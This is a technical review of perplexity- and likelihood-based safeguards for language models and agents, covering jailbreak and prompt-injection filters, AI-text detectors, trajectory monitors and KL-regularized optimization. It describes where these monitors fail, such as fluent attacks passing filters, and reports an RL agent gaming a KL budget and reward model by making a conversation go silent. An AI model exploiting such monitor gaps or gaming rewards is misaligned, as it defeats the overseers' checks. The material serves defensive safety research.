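Some attacks on language models use strings of gibberish that a program has optimized to get past safety training. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two perplexity filters against such strings. One averages surprisal over the whole prompt. The other splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window average. Each filter's threshold was the highest value among a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that all of those requests would pass.

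Both filters caught practically all the optimized strings on each of five models. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues consider such rates too high for rejecting flagged prompts and suggest sending them to other defenses instead.

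Perplexity filters separate readable prompts from unreadable ones, so they can miss harmful prompts that are written fluently. Those prompts use ordinary words in an ordinary order, so their perplexity is not unusually high.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind paper. They tested a perplexity filter on emails containing hidden instructions meant to make an AI assistant leak private data, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter detected 68.75% of the attacks that used unreadable strings and none of those from two methods that produce readable text. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected 75% of the unreadable attacks. In a separate comparison of window lengths, 20 tokens worked best, with 90.5% detection at the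 same false-positive rate.

Shi and colleagues expect the filter to work only on unreadable attacks and to raise false alarms on harmless prompts that contain code, web addresses or mathematics. They also doubt that one threshold can suit every topic. They measured false alarms only on emails, so the false-alarm rate on these other prompts is unknown.

### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors simpler than Binoculars flag a text as machine-written if its perplexity under a single model is low, whereas prompt filters flag text with high perplexity. These detectors mistake predictable human writing for machine output.

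Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors on essays written by people. The detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. But on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, their average false-positive rate was 61.22%, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, and only two essays were flagged by none of them.

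The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others, which suggests that simple wording caused the errors. The two groups of writers also differed in age and assignment, but a further experiment points to wording too. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, perplexity fell and the detectors flagged more of them. ChatGPT's edits might have left traces that the detectors picked up, but such traces can't explain why the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had enriched their vocabulary.

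The gap appears in more than one experiment. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review about medical students, reports a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experimental studies, compared with 3.2% for native speakers. These figures are for AI detectors in general, so low perplexity may not explain the whole difference.

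Detectors also miss a good deal of machine-written text. *AI for scientific integrity*, a review of tools for checking manuscripts, describes a 2023 comparison of students' and ChatGPT's answers to test questions from 32 university courses. The detector GPTZero missed 32% of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's own classifier missed 49%. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

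### How many flags are false

Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an assistant reads a million emails, and 100 of them contain an unreadable attack. At the rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter would catch about 69 of the attacks and flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless emails, or 9,999, so about one flag in 146 would be correct.

In general, if a share π of all texts are targets, the filter detects a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

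share of flags that are correct = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

Half the flags are correct when π = f / (f + d). The table gives this break-even share for several filters. The essay rows combine GPTZero's detection rate with the median false-positive rates from the review, so they are only illustrative.

| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of targets at which half the flags are correct |
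|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings in prompts, whole-prompt filter | About 100% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Unreadable attacks in emails | 68.75% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Machine-written essays, native speakers | 68% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Machine-written essays, non-native speakers | 68% | 55.7% | 45% |

If one email in 10,000 is an attack, the filter must wrongly flag no more than one harmless email in about 14,500 for at least half of its flags to be correct. Confirming such a low rate takes a large test, because a filter that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless emails, more than 40 times that rate, still has a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 1,000.

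False alarms are common in data selection too. If a tenth of a dataset is junk and a filter removes half of the dataset, at least 80% of the removed text is acceptable. This matters little if the developer has more text than the model can use, but a false accusation of cheating can seriously harm a student. An assistant could run a slower check on a flagged email, which makes a moderate number of false alarms tolerable.

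### Testing a threshold in a new domain

There is already evidence that thresholds do not carry over well between languages, models or groups of writers. Wenzek and colleagues needed a separate threshold for each language, and attribute the differences partly to how much Wikipedia text was available for training. Jain and colleagues chose thresholds by the same rule for five models but got very different false-positive rates. The seven detectors worked on American schoolchildren's essays but failed on TOEFL essays.

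A better test would set the threshold on one domain, such as emails, at a false-positive rate of 1%, then apply it unchanged to harmless code, mathematics, web addresses and text in other languages. It should report the false-positive rate for each domain separately, because the overall rate can be low even when the filter fails on one domain. If the filter flags 1% of emails and 30% of code, and a tenth of the traffic is code, the overall rate is 3.9%. With 1,000 harmless items per domain, a true rate of 1% produces about ten flags, give or take three. That sample is large enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 3%, but not from 1.5%.

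The test should also measure AUROC within each domain, for example by comparing harmless code with code that contains an unreadable attack. If AUROC stays high while the false-positive rate rises, the ranking still works and a separate threshold for code would solve the problem. If AUROC falls toward 50%, no threshold will work and the filter needs a different score.

To test detectors of machine-written text, the researchers should have native and non-native speakers of similar age write supervised essays on the same topics and of the same length, then add machine-written essays on those topics. They could set a threshold for each group at the same false-positive rate and compare how many machine-written essays the detector catches at each threshold. If it catches very few at the threshold for non-native writers, adjusting the threshold would protect those writers from being wrongly flagged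 but make the detector nearly useless for their essays.

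## What makes an agent's action record unusual

An agent's trajectory mixes the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' output, whereas an essay usually has one writer. The trajectory's likelihood is defined only after someone chooses which of these tokens to score and what context to give the model.

### Three choices about scoring

The first choice is whether to score only the agent's actions (a) or the observations (o) as well. For a context c, the chain rule splits the surprisal of a trajectory into two sums:

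−log P(trajectory | c) = Σ −log P(aₜ | c, earlier steps) + Σ −log P(oₜ | c, earlier steps, aₜ)

The first sum measures how unexpected the agent's behavior was, and the second measures how unexpected its surroundings were. A monitor can leave the second sum out of the score but keep the observations in the model's context, since an action often makes sense only given what the agent has just seen.

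The second choice is how much of each action to score. A tool call consists of a name and arguments, so

−log P(action) = −log P(tool name) − log P(arguments | tool name)

Forrest and colleagues left out the parameters of system calls, so they scored only the names. The third choice is the context c, which could include the task, the user's history, both or neither.

The log limits these choices, because a monitor can't condition on a request that wasn't recorded. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, lists information that a log may or may not contain, including the inputs and results of each call, the agent's stated reasoning and its permissions.

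### A rare file name and an unusual recipient

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Summarize zeolite_trial_0417.pdf and email the summary to the client." The agent reads the file, summarizes it and emails the summary to an address that hardly anyone else in the company writes to. The table gives invented surprisals, in nats, for three contexts.

| Part of the plan | No context | Given the request | Given the request and the user's past emails |
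|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| File name | 18.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| summarize | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| send_email | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recipient | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 29.0 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Without context, the file name accounts for 62% of the total and the recipient for only 24%. If the agent had sent the same summary to a close colleague (0.5 nats), the plan would still score 22.5. A plan that sends a file with a common name (3 nats) to the unusual address would score only 14.0. The detector would rank the harmless plan above the possible leak because of its file name.

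Adding the request to the context makes the file name predictable, so most of the score now comes from the recipient. Adding the user's past emails, which show that the user writes to that address every week, makes the plan look ordinary. But added context can also make a harmful action look ordinary. If the request had included the address, the recipient would have had almost no surprisal, even if the person making the request was stealing the file. Similarly, an employee who has sent documents to a private account for months will look normal if those emails are in the context.

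Scoring only tool names gives the plan 4.0 nats without context, regardless of who receives the email. Scoring the observations too would make the recipient's effect on the score hard to detect. Suppose the file has 2,000 tokens whose surprisals are independent, with a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3 nats. Its contents would then add about 6,000 nats, with a standard deviation of about 134 nats across files.

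A common sequence of tool calls can also be wrong for a particular case. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It normally looks up the symptoms, analyzes the description and then calls the tool for a department. If it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it has still made a sequence of calls that is common for other patients. The paper's detector therefore checks the order of the calls first and then whether their contents fit together. It uses learned rules instead of likelihood, and it reached F1 scores (which weight precision and recall equally) of 93% and 96% on a benchmark built by the same team.

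### Ranking people instead of days

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audited insider-threat detectors and measured how much the choice of tokens matters. The audit used simulated logs of an organization in which some workers misuse their access according to a script. It turned each day of a worker's activity into a text, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on days from workers who did not misuse their access, and scored each new day by its average surprisal per token.

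Each text contains profile tokens for the date, the worker's place in the organization and simulated personality traits, and behavior tokens for sessions and activities. The test covered 42,468 days from 149 workers, 70 of whom were insiders with 1,362 incident days between them. Angdembay scored the same predictions in three ways.

| Tokens scored | Pooled AUROC | Within-user AUROC |
|---|---|---|
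| All | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| Profile only | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| Behavior only | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The pooled figure compares incident days with any worker's normal days. The within-user figure compares each insider's incident days only with that insider's normal days, then averages over the 70 insiders. Leaving profile tokens out of the score improved the within-user ranking for 58 of those insiders.

Profile tokens can make a normal day score higher than an incident. Suppose each day's text has 40 profile tokens and 40 behavior tokens. Ana has an unusual job, so her profile averages 2.0 nats per token, while her normal behavior averages 1.0. Ben's profile averages 1.0, and his behavior rises from 1.0 to 1.6 on the day he copies confidential files. Averaged over all tokens, Ana scores 1.5 every day and Ben scores 1.3 on his worst day, so an analyst who reviews the highest scores would keep investigating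 Ana. Averaged over behavior tokens alone, Ben's incident scores 1.6 and Ana's days score 1.0.

Angdembay concludes that a score can rank people instead of days, and that pooled AUROC hides this. If w is the share of pairs in which both days belong to the same worker, then

pooled AUROC = w · AUROC within workers + (1 − w) · AUROC across workers

In this test, w is 0.47%, so going from random to perfect ranking of each worker's own days would raise the pooled AUROC by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A score that gave every insider the same high value each day and everyone else the same low value couldn't distinguish an insider's incident from a normal day, so its within-user AUROC would be 50%. If all 149 workers had equally many normal days, its pooled AUROC would still be about 77%, higher than the 66.3% for all tokens.

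Profile information also affects the behavior score, because the model reads the profile before it predicts the behavior. When Angdembay replaced an insider's profile with another worker's, the surprisal of the same behavior rose by 0.15 nats per token in the fine-tuned model and barely changed in the model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model has evidently learned that different people behave differently. This can be useful, since downloading a database is normal for its administrator, but two people can then get different scores for the same actions.

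The audit also tested explanations of the alerts. One common method is to look for the model's internal features that are most active on incident days. Removing five such features made behavior harder to predict, but the effect, compared with that of a control edit, was smaller on incident days than on normal days. The model therefore used these features to predict behavior in general, so the result is weak evidence that they are signs of misuse. The size of such effects also depended heavily on how researchers chose the control edit. In 33 of 34 tests on seven language models, a modest change in the rule for choosing it removed at least 58% of the measured effect.

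The workers and incidents are simulated, so the size of the gain from scoring behavior alone may differ at a real company. AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms an analyst would face at a usable threshold. But the equation holds for any dataset with repeated records from the same people or agents, and within-user figures are easy to report.

### Scoring what the tools return

Observations can drown out actions in a combined score, but they can be informative on their own. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, scored each tool response twice with Qwen3-8B. The model saw only the description of the tools the first time, and also the whole preceding trajectory the second time. The difference is

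G = average surprisal given the trajectory − average surprisal given the tool description

G is a per-token log-likelihood ratio that uses one model with two contexts instead of two models. G was negative for all 53 unaltered responses because the conversation made them easier to predict.

In a simulated retail help desk, the researchers changed one order record returned by the agent's lookups in each task. They replaced the record with an error message, gave the order a false but valid status, or inserted a payment identifier that belonged to someone else.

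| Change to the response | Tasks | Surprisal given the tool description rose | G rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 | 53 | 45 |
| False payment identifier | 37 | 18 | 30 |
| False order status | 46 | 25 | 26 |

The error message looks odd even without the trajectory. The false payment identifier looks odd only in context, and mostly when the correct identifier has already appeared verbatim. G rose in 30 of the 31 tasks where it had and in none of the other six. The false status went undetected about half the time, because detecting it usually requires understanding what the customer has said or working through the store's policy.

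The altered responses that were hardest to detect weren't the least harmful. After an error message, the agent's most probable next action usually stayed the same. It changed in 28 cases, and in 16 of those it became another lookup. After a false status, it changed in 15 cases. Nine of those changes were to actions that alter the store's records, and none was to a tool that checks the current state again. G measures whether a response fits the text before it, and a response that fits well can still lead the agent to cancel the wrong order.

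Xu and colleagues tested one model, one domain and one type of lookup. They also replayed a fixed sequence of correct actions, so the results show what the agent was inclined to do next, not whether it would have finished the task. The results are still a good reason to report action and observation scores separately. A high observation score points to a broken or compromised tool, while a high action score points to the agent or its instructions.

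### Lettered options for a robot's next step

The probability of an action written in ordinary language depends on the length of the wording, and other wordings of the same action take up part of the probability.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. A language model proposes four next steps with different meanings. The software labels them A to D, adds option E, "an option not listed here", and asks the model which is correct. Each step's score is the probability the model assigns to its letter, so every score covers a single token.

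Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. The model might assign a probability of 0.5 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.15 to everything else. The robot keeps every option with a probability above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, both bowls remain, so the robot asks a person which one to use. If only one option had remained, the robot would have acted without asking.

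The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 such examples and chose the threshold so that the correct step would be among the remaining options in, say, 85% of new cases. They score a plan with several steps by its least probable step, so one doubtful step gives the plan a low score even if the other steps are easy. The method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives they tested.

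A monitor could borrow the idea by placing the agent's actual action among the options and reading the probability of its letter. That would remove the effect of a long file name. But the score would depend on the other options, and an action that the model would never have proposed could end up under E, together with every other unlisted action. The planner was also designed to measure doubt about the correct step, not novelty. Its guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same source as the 400 examples, and a novelty detector is supposed to check whether they do.

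### Detectors trained on trajectories

Researchers can also train a detector directly on trajectories instead of using a language model's probabilities. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) turns each step into an embedding and trains a small recurrent network on 5,752 normal trajectories. The network learns to match a plan to its task and to reconstruct the sequence of steps. A plan looks anomalous if it doesn't suit the task or the network reconstructs it poorly.

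To create test anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal plans. In one example, a telephone company's agent suddenly searches for new applications to download. Trajectory Guard reached F1 scores of 88% and 94% on two collections of such plans. The best standard method that averages step embeddings reached 69%, close to the 63% that flagging every plan would achieve. Advani attributes the low score to the averaging, which dilutes the odd steps. Trajectory Guard also did worse on long plans, with an F1 of 96% for plans of two to five steps and 87% for those with more than ten.

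*Trajectory Guard* also reports that the detector caught 86% of the bad trajectories in one outside collection and 92% in another. Those collections contain no normal trajectories, so a detector that flags everything would have scored 100%. On the GPT-5 test, the reported precision and recall imply that the detector flags about 5% of normal plans. At that rate, if one plan in 1,000 were anomalous, fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

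In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their detector on both normal and anomalous behavior. They altered a step in each of 31,742 expert trajectories and had a language model continue from there, so that the rest of the record would follow from the mistake. The anomalies include failed tasks, wasted steps, and agents that carry on when they should stop. The detector is a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the pairs of original and altered trajectories. They compared it with general models that received only instructions.

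| Measure | Best general model | TrajAD |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies (F1, averaged over both classes) | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| Naming the first wrong step and its content | 9.1% | 53.8% |

Identifying the faulty step is more useful than giving a single score, because the agent can return to the step before it and try again. A version trained without any household-robot tasks still reached 83.1% at detecting anomalies in them, but it located the faulty step less often (38.3%).

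Neither study tested surprisal, so these results don't show whether the trained detectors are better than likelihood. Both studies also rely on anomalies written by a language model. In *TrajAD*, the language model also wrote everything after the altered step, so the detector could partly be learning to recognize that model's style. The household-robot test used new tasks, but the anomalies came from the same procedure. Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity. A classifier trained this way approximates a likelihood ratio between normal records and generated anomalies, and real failures may look quite different from those anomalies.

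### Loops that look normal at every step

Liu and colleagues count repeated actions as anomalies because each action can be plausible on its own even when the sequence makes no progress. Such loops are common. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that two models made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4% and 28.9% of their runs.

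*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated call that returns the same observation as before, so an agent that checks every minute whether a program has finished isn't looping once the answer changes. Averaged across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Loops also became more common when the software shortened the agent's history to save space. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%.

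One of their experiments shows how much a likelihood score depends on context. They took 300 points in shortened histories and had the agent choose its next action with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when it could see the record and in 48.8% when it couldn't. As probabilities, these rates correspond to surprisals of 3.4 and 0.7 nats. A monitor that reads only the agent's shortened history may therefore assign a repeated call a low surprisal. With the full history, the first repeat should stand out more, but later ones become predictable, as repeated sentences do.

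Chen and colleagues find loops by comparing each call and its result with all the earlier ones, which requires no probabilities. *CANDID* (2026) adds rules to detect agents that alternate between two, three or four actions. Both methods are better suited to finding loops than surprisal because they check for repetition directly, but they miss repetition that happens outside the record. For example, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents readily started background processes with no stopping condition when people made harmless requests, which leaves only one ordinary command in the record.

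### A dataset for comparing the choices

Two options for observations, two for arguments and four for context (the task, the user, both or neither) give 16 possible scores. A useful dataset would let researchers compute all of them with the same model on the same trajectories. It would need complete records from many users over many days, including requests, arguments, tool responses and permissions. Permissions matter because a common action can still be forbidden to the agent that takes it.

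Reviewers should label separately whether each action was unusual for the user, unusual for the task, or harmful, and which step caused the problem. The anomalies should come from several sources, such as real incidents, human testers and more than one language model. Researchers could then leave one source out of training and use it to test whether a detector has learned more than the habits of a single generator.

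Matched sets of plans would be especially informative. Each set would contain four versions of the same plan, combining a common or rare file name with a usual or unauthorized recipient. A good score for detecting leaks would rise with the unauthorized recipient and barely change with the rare file name. Similar sets could add a long but harmless tool response or repeat a call an extra time.

With 100,000 normal trajectories, a threshold that flags one in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 20%. A thousand anomalies would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within about three percentage points. Researchers should set the threshold on normal data alone and report both within-user and pooled results. The best score may differ between labels. For example, conditioning on the user's history should help find a stolen account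 but may hide an employee who has been leaking files all along.

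## Whether an optimizing agent's bad plans look unlikely

The bad plans in those datasets come from accidents, testers or language models that altered a normal record. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest reward can produce a different kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system meant to reduce cancer rates that does so by increasing the rate of another fatal disease. People hardly ever propose this, so a model of ordinary behavior, called the base policy, should assign it a low probability. If harmful plans are generally improbable under the base policy, a limit on how improbable a plan can be would exclude them without anyone listing them in advance.

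### Sampling from the best 1% of ordinary plans

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was announcing a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor that turns this hope into a theorem. Her method, quantilization, ranks plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q of the base policy's plans. If p(x) is the base policy's probability for plan x, the quantilizer's probability is

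Q(x) = p(x) / q for plans in the best fraction, and 0 for all others

With q = 1%, a quantilizer could draw 10,000 plans from the base policy, rank them and choose randomly among the best 100. No plan becomes more than 100 times as probable as it was under the base policy. If one in a million of the base policy's plans is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's plans is. Expected harm of any kind also rises by a factor of at most 100, even if nobody can recognize the harm. Taylor shows that quantilization is the best strategy among those with this guarantee.

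The limit is only as good as the base policy. If one ordinary plan in 100 is harmful and the utility estimate happens to favor exactly those, every plan the quantilizer picks could be harmful. The limit also keeps good unusual plans rare, such as a brilliant idea that people would have once in a million attempts.

Taylor found that quantilizers do poorly when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose an agent makes ten separate decisions with q = 1%. A particular combination of ten choices can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as probable as under the base policy. If each choice does separate harm, the total expected harm is still at most 100 times the base policy's. But ten small bank transfers, each harmless alone, can together empty an account. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once restores the limit of 100 times, but the agent then has to commit to its whole plan at the start, including how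 it will respond to events.

### What a KL penalty limits

Developers more often use a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more probable, and the reward is usually only a proxy for what the developer wants. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* describes the penalty as the most common way to keep a proxy accurate when it was learned from the base policy's outputs, but adds that it limits how much the agent can learn. The agent's policy π maximizes

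average reward − β · KL(π ‖ base)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Since KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, an agent that always carries out the same plan has a divergence equal to that plan's surprisal under the base policy. For an agent with varied plans, the entropy offsets much of the surprisal. This is an advantage over a threshold on single plans, which would reject many harmless plans because of a rare file name.

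But because the penalty is an average, it can stay small even if the agent occasionally chooses a very improbable plan. Suppose a disastrous plan has a base probability of one in a million. Always choosing it gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base policy, while choosing it 1% of the time and otherwise copying the base policy gives only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base policy, so one can compare it with a KL limit of 4.6 nats.

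| Limit | Highest possible probability of the disastrous plan |
|---|---|
| Reject every plan above 13 nats | 0 |
| Quantilization with q = 1% | 0.01% |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | 38% |

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the policy that maximizes the penalized reward:

π(x) = base(x) · exp(reward(x) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two outputs are equally probable under the base policy, the reward alone decides which one the agent prefers. With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 1 multiplies an output's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The penalty therefore keeps a harmful plan less probable than a harmless one only if the base policy already makes it so much less probable that the extra reward can't compensate.

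### Why an imitator cannot rule out simple behavior

The base policy is normally a model trained to imitate people, and it can give some probability to things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an optimizer can exploit this. They first point out that an agent can have a small KL divergence from the imitator without having a small one from people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence of people from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

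Their main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that predicts people's next action. Each program's initial weight halves with every additional bit of length. The imitator then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the data.

Any program that predicts office workers well can be extended with the clause "if the building's alarm plays music, do X from then on." Until an alarm plays music, the two programs make identical predictions, so data can't change their relative weight. If the clause takes 20 bits, the extended program has about a millionth of the weight of the original. When an alarm does play music, the imitator must therefore give X a probability of at least roughly one in a million, even if no worker would do it. A complicated X would need a longer clause and could have a far lower probability, so the imitator is least able to rule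 out simple behavior in new situations.

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies this to an X that obtains nearly the highest possible reward. For any event E that has just happened for the first time, there is a policy with nearly optimal value whose KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ)

(The published formula includes a conversion factor that makes the limit looser.) K is the length of the shortest program that describes something.

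| Term | What the program has to contain |
|---|---|
| d | Code to search for good plans and to update beliefs, the same in every case |
| K(U) | The utility function, which is short if the agent simply adds up its rewards |
| K(E) | A test for the new event |
| K(v · ξ) | The value the agent aims for, multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far |

The last term is the hardest to assess, though one can sometimes choose v to make the product a simple number. None of the terms grows with the agent's remaining lifetime. The agent incurs a penalty once, for switching to the policy. Afterwards, the imitator predicts the policy's actions almost perfectly, because by then the programs with the added clause have nearly all the weight.

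More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, since an event that has already happened can't trigger the switch. Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extremely slow. The complexity of the simplest event that will later happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this problem with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

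The theorem doesn't show that the number of nats needed is small in practice. If the four terms add up to 1,000 bits, the upper bound is 693 nats, and a developer who allows 20 nats has no reason to worry about this particular bound. But the actual number could be much lower.

### A teacher who falls silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral writes the student's lines and also serves as the base policy. After each of the student's replies, another model rates how positive it sounds from 0 to 1, and the agent receives the rating as its reward. Each conversation ends at 256 tokens.

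An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore designed a network that cannot exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

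With a limit of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tends to fall silent too, and an empty reply earns a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns, which left room for more replies and so more reward. The first few silences accounted for most of the nats used. After those, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further silence, much as language models do for a sentence that keeps repeating. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent couldn't guarantee silence, but it used almost all 10 to make silence more likely.

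GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The figures show how often it preferred the more heavily optimized agent.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty lines were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token, which falls as a conversation gets longer.

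They also argue that Mixtral overestimates how often people behave this way. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something whose base probability is at least e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is further from human behavior than its budget suggests. But they didn't count such conversations, and the 10-nat agent was silent only some of the time. An agent that follows a pattern in half of its conversations can stay within 10 nats even if the pattern's base probability is one in two billion.

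A surprisal threshold would probably miss the silent teacher, because silence is more predictable than conversation once it has begun. The one-time surprisal of the switch to silence would also be hard to detect, because just two names with a probability of one in 1,000 each have a combined surprisal of 13.8 nats, which is more than the smaller budget.

The researchers acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic and that Mixtral and their training method are too weak to test the theory directly. Silence is simple, but not because it is optimal, so the experiment doesn't confirm that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. It does show that a trained agent can use a small budget to push a real model into simple behavior that the model would rarely produce by itself.

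### An imitator that asks for help

The problem arises only with an optimizer, since a plan with a probability of one in 22,000 stays rare if one just samples from the imitator. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the optimizer but regularizing it to a more cautious imitator.

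This pessimistic imitator ranks its explanations by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that explanation and all those ranked above it. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any remaining explanation assigns it. Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The imitator drops the third because 0.1 is less than 0.2 · 1.0.

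| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the report | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Call the manager | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete the records | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would assign deleting the records a probability of at least 0.3 · 0.2 = 6%. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero, and so must any policy with a finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator. The three lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, so the pessimistic imitator has a 0.2 probability of asking a person for help.

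If the true explanation of people's behavior is among those that remain, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Any policy that stays within a KL budget of this imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the people. The true explanation remains at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times that explanation's initial weight, which nobody knows. A very small α is safer but keeps more explanations, which presumably leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. The requests still become rarer, since the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite.

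No one can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation that they would trust when a catastrophe is possible. Using several models in place of all the explanations might be a step toward such an approximation, but the models could all make the same mistake. The researchers also accept that the method would limit a system capable of making much better plans than people do.

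### Pessimism about the reward

Later work often applies pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. If several reward models disagree about a plan, the agent can assume that the lower estimates are closer to the truth. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula for doing this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's preferences provide the training data for the reward:

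pessimistic reward = −β · log (average of exp(−reward / β))

If two equally credible models give a plan rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5, while the pessimistic reward is 0.38 with β = 1 and 0.07 with β = 0.1.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, go further and remove the KL penalty. They train the reward model to fit people's recorded preferences while giving low scores to the outputs an optimizer would choose. When they used it to select the highest-scoring of several summaries, its selections beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary reward model. They also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without any penalty, and it performed well despite a high KL divergence from the training data, so distance from ordinary output does not by itself make an output bad.

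*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still penalizes unfamiliar outputs, but measures unfamiliarity in a learned representation instead of using token probabilities. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing the best of N samples. Its proofs cover a deliberately simplified setting, described in the paper as an unrealistic model of language. Both methods address the same problem as a KL penalty, but they aim to detect where the reward is unreliable, and a plan can be unusual without being hard to evaluate.

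### Ordinary actions with unusual outcomes

A penalty on actions can also miss harm that builds up over time. Suppose a controller moves a dial up or down by one notch each minute, and the base policy does each half the time. A policy that moves it down 55% of the time has a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.005 nats per decision. But after 1,000 decisions, the dial is 100 notches lower on average, more than three times the base policy's standard deviation of 32 notches.

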